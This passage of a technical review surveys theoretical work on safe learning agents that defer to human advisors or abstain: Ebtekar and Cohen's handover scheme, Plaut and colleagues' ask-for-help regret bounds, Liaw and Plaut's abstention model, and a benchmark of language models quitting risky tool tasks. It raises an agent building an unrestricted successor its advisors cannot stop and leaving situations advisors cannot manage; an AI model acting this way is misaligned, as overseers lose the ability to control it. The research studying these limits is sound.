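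The same mechanism also affects events that the agent didn't cause. The first time the dam cracks, the moment is novel, so an agent with a large enough L hands over to the engineers. They may stay in charge for many steps, because "ten hours after the first crack" takes only a few more bits to describe than the crack itself. Ebtekar and Cohen present such handovers as an advantage, since an advisor can take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. This is sensible if the engineers can deal with the crack, but if they can't, the agent gives up control in the kind of emergency where people would most want a more capable agent.

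Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that more powerful or adventurous advisors might help, if formal verification could establish that they were safe. Such advisors would make more actions available to the agent, but somebody would first have to build one that was both capable and safe.

An advisor who takes over also has to continue from whatever the agent and the other advisors have done. Ebtekar and Cohen say researchers need to study whether an advisor can reliably avoid causing a catastrophe under these conditions. A reader of Kosoy's work raised the same difficulty in 2018 with the half-built nuclear reactor. The agent plans as though it would never hand over control, so the handcuffs give it no reason to leave things in a state its advisors understand.

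The agent might also create a successor without the handcuffs. An advisor could then be unable to stop the successor, even after taking over from the original agent. If a short program could recognize the creation of such a successor, and no advisor had ever created one, a large enough L would prevent the agent from doing so. But a successor might be hard to distinguish from the other software that the agent and its advisors run every day, and Ebtekar and Cohen leave the problem open.

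Nobody can run the agent as Ebtekar and Cohen define it, because no computer can calculate its beliefs. The 2020 design can be limited to events that a program can recognize quickly, but the resulting algorithm is still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen cite evidence that neural networks share some of their agent's preference for simple explanations, and hope that existing machine learning methods could approximate the agent. They report no experiments, and expect testing will be needed to find out whether any value of L gives an acceptable balance of safety and performance.

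### One unsafe advisor is enough

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent can have several advisors. This is an advantage for performance, because the theorem compares the agent with whichever advisor would do best at the time, but a disadvantage for safety, because the agent avoids only what all the advisors avoid. With L at the minimum for a given event, a single advisor who causes that event removes the protection against it. If ten advisors each have an independent 1 per cent chance of ever causing a flood, the chance that at least one of them does is nearly 10 per cent.

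The rules let any advisor take the safety handovers, so designers could reserve them for the advisor they trust most. But the performance guarantee covers only advisors who also get random turns, and these turns never stop completely. An advisor with even a one-in-a-million chance of causing a flood on each turn will cause one if the agent runs long enough.

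## From 2024: matching a fallible advisor while asking less and less

If every advisor has some chance of causing a flood, we can't guarantee that an agent learning from them will never cause one. It might still be possible to guarantee that the agent adds very little to the risk. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved a guarantee of this kind in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their agent survives nearly as often as its advisor would have, even if the advisor is mediocre or dangerous, and asks for help on a shrinking fraction of steps.

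They also wanted to avoid Bayesian beliefs. Kosoy's agents and those of Ebtekar and Cohen assign probabilities to possible worlds and update these probabilities, which requires either a short list of worlds or more computation than anyone has. The new agent only needs to judge how similar its current situation is to earlier ones.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

On each step, the agent sees an input x that describes its situation, and chooses an action y. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of getting through the step without a catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The agent's chance of surviving T steps is therefore the product

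μ(x₁, y₁) × μ(x₂, y₂) × … × μ(x_T, y_T)

Most learning theory adds payoffs up instead. A single step with a payoff of 0 lowers the sum by one unit out of T, but it would make the product 0.

Regret here is the advisor's product minus the agent's, both calculated on the inputs the agent encounters. Plaut and colleagues require the total regret to go to zero as T grows. Sublinear regret would not be enough. Suppose an agent adds a risk of 1/√T on every step. Its average added risk vanishes as T grows, but when T is a million, the added risk is one in a thousand per step, and the agent's chance of surviving all million steps is about e^(−1000).

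The total risk can shrink as the number of steps, T, increases, because the agent knows T in advance and is more careful on every step when T is large.

The agent never observes its payoffs, since in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the advisor's actions, so its behaviour can't depend on the payoffs. The guarantee therefore holds for every admissible payoff function at once.

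### Local generalization

To ask less often, the agent has to apply what it learned in one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can do this safely when the two are close together. Let π(x) be the advisor's action in situation x. The assumption, which they call local generalization, is that for some fixed number L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

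The left side compares two actions taken in situation x, the one the advisor would take there and the one the advisor would take in x′. If x′ is similar to x, copying the advisor's action from x′ must be almost as safe as asking the advisor what to do in x.

In a later paper, Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 mm wide and the other 3.1 mm. The risk of cancer is probably about the same, so a doctor's decision about one is a good guide to the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description that recorded only the width. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know this description or the value of L, but it needs a reliable measure of distance based on the description.

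The assumption excludes any situation where a fatal action differs only slightly from a correct one. In Kosoy's search for a secret plan, a single wrong digit turns the right string into a fatal one. Local generalization fails if the two strings count as similar, but if they count as far apart, every string is unfamiliar and the agent has to ask about each one.

Some such assumption is necessary. Without it, any departure from the advisor's action might be fatal, so the agent would have to avoid every mistake. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even in settings their main theorem covers.

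### Many small mistakes in unfamiliar places

Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues show that if the number of questions grows more slowly than T, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the advisor is certain to survive and the agent is almost certain not to. This holds even if the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1 and the agent knows L and every input in advance.

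For the proof, they divide the interval from 0 to 1 into f equal sections, in each of which one of two actions is correct. The correct action has a payoff of 1 throughout the section. The wrong action has a payoff of 1 at both edges, which falls in a straight line to 1 − L/(2f) at the midpoint. Since both actions are safe at the edges, the correct action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An agent that asks in one section therefore learns nothing about the others.

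The number of sections must be larger than the number of questions but smaller than T. If there were as many sections as steps, a wrong guess would do so little harm that even an agent that always guessed wrong would survive with a probability of about e^(−L/2) or more, which is 61 per cent when L is 1.

Suppose L is 1, T is a million, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a world with 10,000 sections. It has no information about at least 9,000 of them, so it has to guess on roughly 900,000 steps and is wrong on about half. A wrong guess carries a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average and never more than 1 in 20,000. These risks add up to 11.25, so the agent survives with a probability of e^(−11.25), or about 1 in 77,000.

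### Copying the advisor, and asking when nothing similar has come up

In that construction, the advisor's policy gets more complicated as T grows. Plaut and colleagues obtain their positive result by assuming that the agent knows a set of policies that contains the advisor's and is simple by one of two standard measures.

The VC dimension of a set of policies is the largest number of inputs on which the set can produce every possible pattern of two actions. Policies that take one action below some cutoff and another above it have VC dimension 1, because no such policy can take the above-cutoff action on the lower of two inputs and the below-cutoff action on the higher one. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an adversary who chooses the inputs can force on the best possible learner. It is infinite for these policies, because the adversary can keep choosing inputs in the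 middle of the range where the cutoff could still lie.

The theorem covers sets with a finite Littlestone dimension for any inputs. It also covers sets with a finite VC dimension if the inputs are "smooth", meaning that no region is ever more than a fixed number of times as likely as under a uniform distribution. Smoothness prevents an adversary from aiming precisely at the cutoff.

The algorithm has a caution parameter ε, and each input consists of n numbers. The agent starts with a finite list of policies that approximates the whole set, and gives each one equal weight. On each step, the agent does the following.

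1. With probability 1/√(εT), it asks the advisor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have chosen differently.
2. Otherwise, it picks a policy at random, in proportion to the weights, and looks up the action that this policy recommends.
3. It searches its stored examples for the most similar input on which the advisor took that same action. If the distance is greater than ε^(1/n), the agent asks the advisor and stores the answer.
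4. If a stored example is close enough, the agent takes the action without asking.

The random questions keep the number of wrong actions to about εT. The check for unfamiliar inputs keeps the cost of each one below about Lε^(1/n), because the agent acts alone only if the advisor has done the same thing in a similar situation. Multiplying the two gives a total regret of order LTε^(1 + 1/n). If ε is T^(−2n/(2n+1)), then, leaving out logarithms,

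regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the number of questions is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

With n = 1 and a million steps, and leaving out constants, the regret is 0.01 and the agent asks 100,000 questions, or one for every ten steps. Both the regret and the fraction of steps with a question go to zero as T grows. Plaut and colleagues conclude that an agent that can learn a class of policies when no mistake is fatal can also learn it when some mistakes are, provided that the agent can ask for help and similar situations call for similar actions.

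### From survival to reward

An agent can survive without accomplishing anything. The 2024 paper ended with the open question of whether an agent could also earn high rewards in an MDP with traps and no resets, while asking the advisor for help less and less often. The following year, Plaut and colleagues showed that it could, even when there are infinitely many states and the agent may never see the same one twice.

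Regret now means the advisor's expected total reward minus the agent's, where both start from the same state and each follows its own trajectory. Unlike episodic regret, this measure counts the whole loss from entering a trap. The proof starts with an ordinary learning algorithm and adapts it through three reductions.

1. The ordinary algorithm sees the correct answer after every step. The modified one asks at random on an average of k steps out of T and learns only from those, which increases its regret by a factor of at most T/k.
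2. The agent adds a check for unfamiliar states, this time with a distance threshold of ε. Each remaining mistake adds at most Lε to the risk of catastrophe.
3. The same agent, without further changes, now acts in an MDP. Its regret in total reward is at most T + 1 times the total risk it added.

The last reduction works because the survival guarantee holds for every admissible payoff function. The proof uses payoffs that track the probability of moving into particular sets of states. The agent can't do much worse than the advisor on any of these, so at each step its distribution over states must be almost the same as the advisor's would have been. It therefore earns almost the same reward.

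The regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), again without logarithms. The exponent is 3/4 for n = 1 and 21/22 for n = 10. The table shows the resulting fraction of steps on which the agent asks, with all constants set to 1.

| Numbers needed to describe a state (n) | Exponent | Steps with a question, T = 1 million | T needed to bring this down to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
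| 1 | 3/4 | 3.2% | 10⁸ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% | 10¹² |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ |

Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that for large n these bounds are barely sublinear. The agent needs an example near every state it might visit, and the number of examples this takes grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. They note that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko, which assumes the agent can recover from any mistake, has the same exponent. The slow rate therefore seems to come from the size of the space rather than from allowing for traps. Starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

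The theorem also assumes that the agent measures distances perfectly, and Plaut and colleagues describe reliably detecting unfamiliar situations as a major open problem. If the agent mistakes an unfamiliar state for a familiar one, it acts without asking the advisor in a state where local generalization does not usefully limit the damage.

Another benefit of the close match between the agent's states and the advisor's is that the agent would rarely create a situation the advisor would never have created, like the half-built nuclear reactor the advisor had to take over. But the agent would also rarely achieve anything the advisor couldn't. At the failing dam, an agent that matches the slow engineers would almost certainly fail to save the town, as they would.

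### Different assumptions from the results of 2019

Plaut and colleagues know of only two earlier papers that use outside help to bound an agent's regret in reward in an MDP with traps. One is Kosoy's 2019 paper and the other is *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard, Mann and colleagues, 2019). Both assume a finite number of states.

Maillard and colleagues have the agent specify a policy and receive a roll-out, a record of what happens when that policy runs for a while, instead of asking what an advisor would do. This requires no competent advisor, but it does require a way to run the policy without trapping the agent, such as an accurate simulator. They prove that in a large class of MDPs with traps, a measure called "active regret" grows only in proportion to √T, while the roll-outs contain on the order of log T transitions. In tests on small grids, their algorithm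 did better than two standard ones, R-Max and UCRL.

These rates are far better than T^(3/4), but Plaut and colleagues point out that the regret bound includes an environment-dependent parameter that roughly measures how bad an irreversible action can be. In the worst case, both the bound and the number of roll-outs grow in proportion to T. Their own bound covers every environment that satisfies their assumptions, however bad its traps are.

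Kosoy's agent knows the rewards and its advisor never enters a trap, so the agent can try different safe actions and approach the optimal policy. The agent of Plaut and colleagues sees no rewards and has no model of the world, so it cannot find out that the advisor's choice is poor, but its advisor may take fatal actions. If the advisor's usual action in some state is fatal 1 per cent of the time, the agent copies it and runs the same risk. Kosoy's condition rules out such an advisor.

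The advisor in these theorems always takes the same action in the same state, though, so occasional slips have to be modeled as risks attached to an action.

Plaut and colleagues also write that both earlier regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of states. This doesn't match Kosoy's published theorem, which has no explicit term for the number of states and depends on the number of hypotheses instead.

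### What it is worth to match a fallible advisor

An advisor with a one in ten thousand risk of causing a catastrophe on each step has about a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one over 1,000 steps, but only about a 0.005 per cent chance over 100,000 steps. At one decision per second, 100,000 steps take a little more than a day. An agent that matches this advisor for that long is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

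The 2024 guarantee is even weaker than this, because it measures a difference between two probabilities. An agent that caused a catastrophe on its first step would have a regret of only 0.00005, the advisor's entire chance of survival, so it would look excellent if judged by regret alone.

The 2025 paper partly corrects this by also comparing the logarithms of the two probabilities. A regret of 0.01 then means that the agent's chance of surviving is about 99 per cent of the advisor's, so an agent that destroyed everything at once would fail the test. However, this version requires every action to have a minimum chance of survival, and the bound gets worse as that minimum falls. An agent with a regret of 0.01 also still has almost no chance of surviving if the advisor's own chance is only 0.005 per cent.

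The guarantee about reward has the same weakness. If each step before a catastrophe gives a reward of 1 and each step afterwards gives 0, the advisor's expected total is about 10,000, however long the run continues. Once T is much larger than that, every agent has a small regret per step, even one that enters the trap immediately.

The guarantee is reassuring only if the advisor's risk on each step is small compared with 1/T. To survive 100,000 steps with 99 per cent probability, an advisor can run an average risk of only about one in ten million per step. A run ten times as long requires an advisor ten times as safe. With no limit on the length of the run, this requirement comes close to the old assumption that the advisor never makes a fatal mistake.

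Plaut and colleagues recognize that their bound becomes trivial if the advisor is unlikely to survive. They think high-stakes applications should have an advisor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application where no such advisor exists. They add that their bounds show how quickly the agent could become unsafe, which would let people stop it in time. With the advisor in the example, people might stop the agent after 1,000 steps.

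This is good advice for robot surgery, because a hospital without a safe supervisor for the robot can keep using human surgeons. It doesn't help the town below the failing dam, which faces the flood whether or not anyone uses an agent.

### Abstaining instead of asking

An advisor may also be unavailable. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, argue that as AI systems multiply, giving each one a human supervisor may become impractical. They replace the advisor with an option to do nothing.

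Their agent already has a policy that works well in familiar conditions but may behave unpredictably elsewhere. On each step it sees an input drawn at random from a fixed distribution and chooses whether to abstain or commit. Abstaining always gives a reward of 0. Committing means following the existing policy, for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative.

An input's distance from the origin measures how unfamiliar it is. The reward for committing is positive at the origin and changes by at most L per unit of distance. The agent learns about this reward only when it commits. Regret is the difference between the agent's total reward and that of an agent that always knows whether committing or abstaining is better.

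Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary in this model. If very unfamiliar inputs are common enough for the average distance to be infinite, an agent that commits on its first step without looking at the input can have infinite expected regret. Many standard algorithms begin this way, by trying every action at least once.

They also show that caution can't always succeed. Suppose L is 1 and all 1,000 inputs lie at a distance of 1,000. In one world, committing always earns 1, and in another it always loses 999. An agent that never commits gives up a total of 1,000 in the first world, while an agent that commits even once loses 999 in the second. As in the two environments with a trap, the agent can't find out which world it is in without committing.

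Between these extremes, their algorithm experiments only where a mistake would do limited harm. It draws a trusted region of radius ln T around the origin and divides it into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)). It always abstains outside the region. In each cube, it commits until its results show that committing anywhere in that cube would have a negative reward, and then abstains there permanently. For a million steps, the radius is about 14, so a single bad experiment can lose at most about 14L.

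The regret is at most of order

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (probability that an input lies outside the region)

where σ² measures the noise in the rewards. Both terms grow more slowly than T for any fixed distribution of inputs. But even with n = 1 and all constants set to 1, the first term is smaller than T only beyond about 24 million steps. With n = 10, it takes about 10³⁹⁰ steps. The second term reflects the opportunities the agent misses by abstaining. If the chance of an input beyond distance r is 1/r, an agent with a million steps abstains on about 7 per cent of them for this reason alone.

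Liaw and Plaut point out that no error in this model is permanently ruinous. A loss of a million is a disaster for an agent with a million steps, but an agent with a trillion steps can make up for it. They leave true traps to future work.

Language models can also abstain. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks with tools such as bank accounts and smart locks. The instructions were harmless but left out important details, and the simulator was designed to make failures likely. Each model attempted the tasks under three prompts. The first was the usual one, the second added that the model could quit, and the third told it to quit whenever it couldn't rule out negative consequences or needed more information.

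Another language model graded the results from 0 to 3. The explicit instructions raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Offering the option to quit without these instructions raised safety by only 0.17, and Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a "compulsion to act". The effect of the explicit instructions varied widely between models. Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72 per cent of the tasks and its safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B never quit and became slightly less safe.

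Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that helpfulness may have fallen so little because the models quit tasks they would have handled badly anyway. The tasks also favoured quitting, because quitting ended the simulation immediately, before it could show any harm that inaction might have caused.

If nobody acted at the failing dam for 1,000 hours, the town would have only a 37 per cent chance of surviving. Liaw and Plaut state explicitly that their agent can always abstain safely, which is true only if inaction never causes a catastrophe. The option to abstain works like an advisor who always recommends doing nothing and is never fatally wrong. If abstaining could also be ruinous, the agent would again have to choose between two actions, either of which might be fatal, with no safe way to tell them apart.

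One could instead define the reward for abstaining as 0, whatever happens to the town, and score every other action by how much it improves on that. The limit on the reward for committing then becomes a problem. Liaw and Plaut justify it by saying that a single action rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit. But repairing the dam would preserve all the value the town could ever produce, a benefit that grows with the horizon. Under the fixed limit, a missed repair is penalized no more than any other missed opportunity, and if failing dams are unfamiliar enough to fall outside the trusted region, the agent will never attempt a repair.
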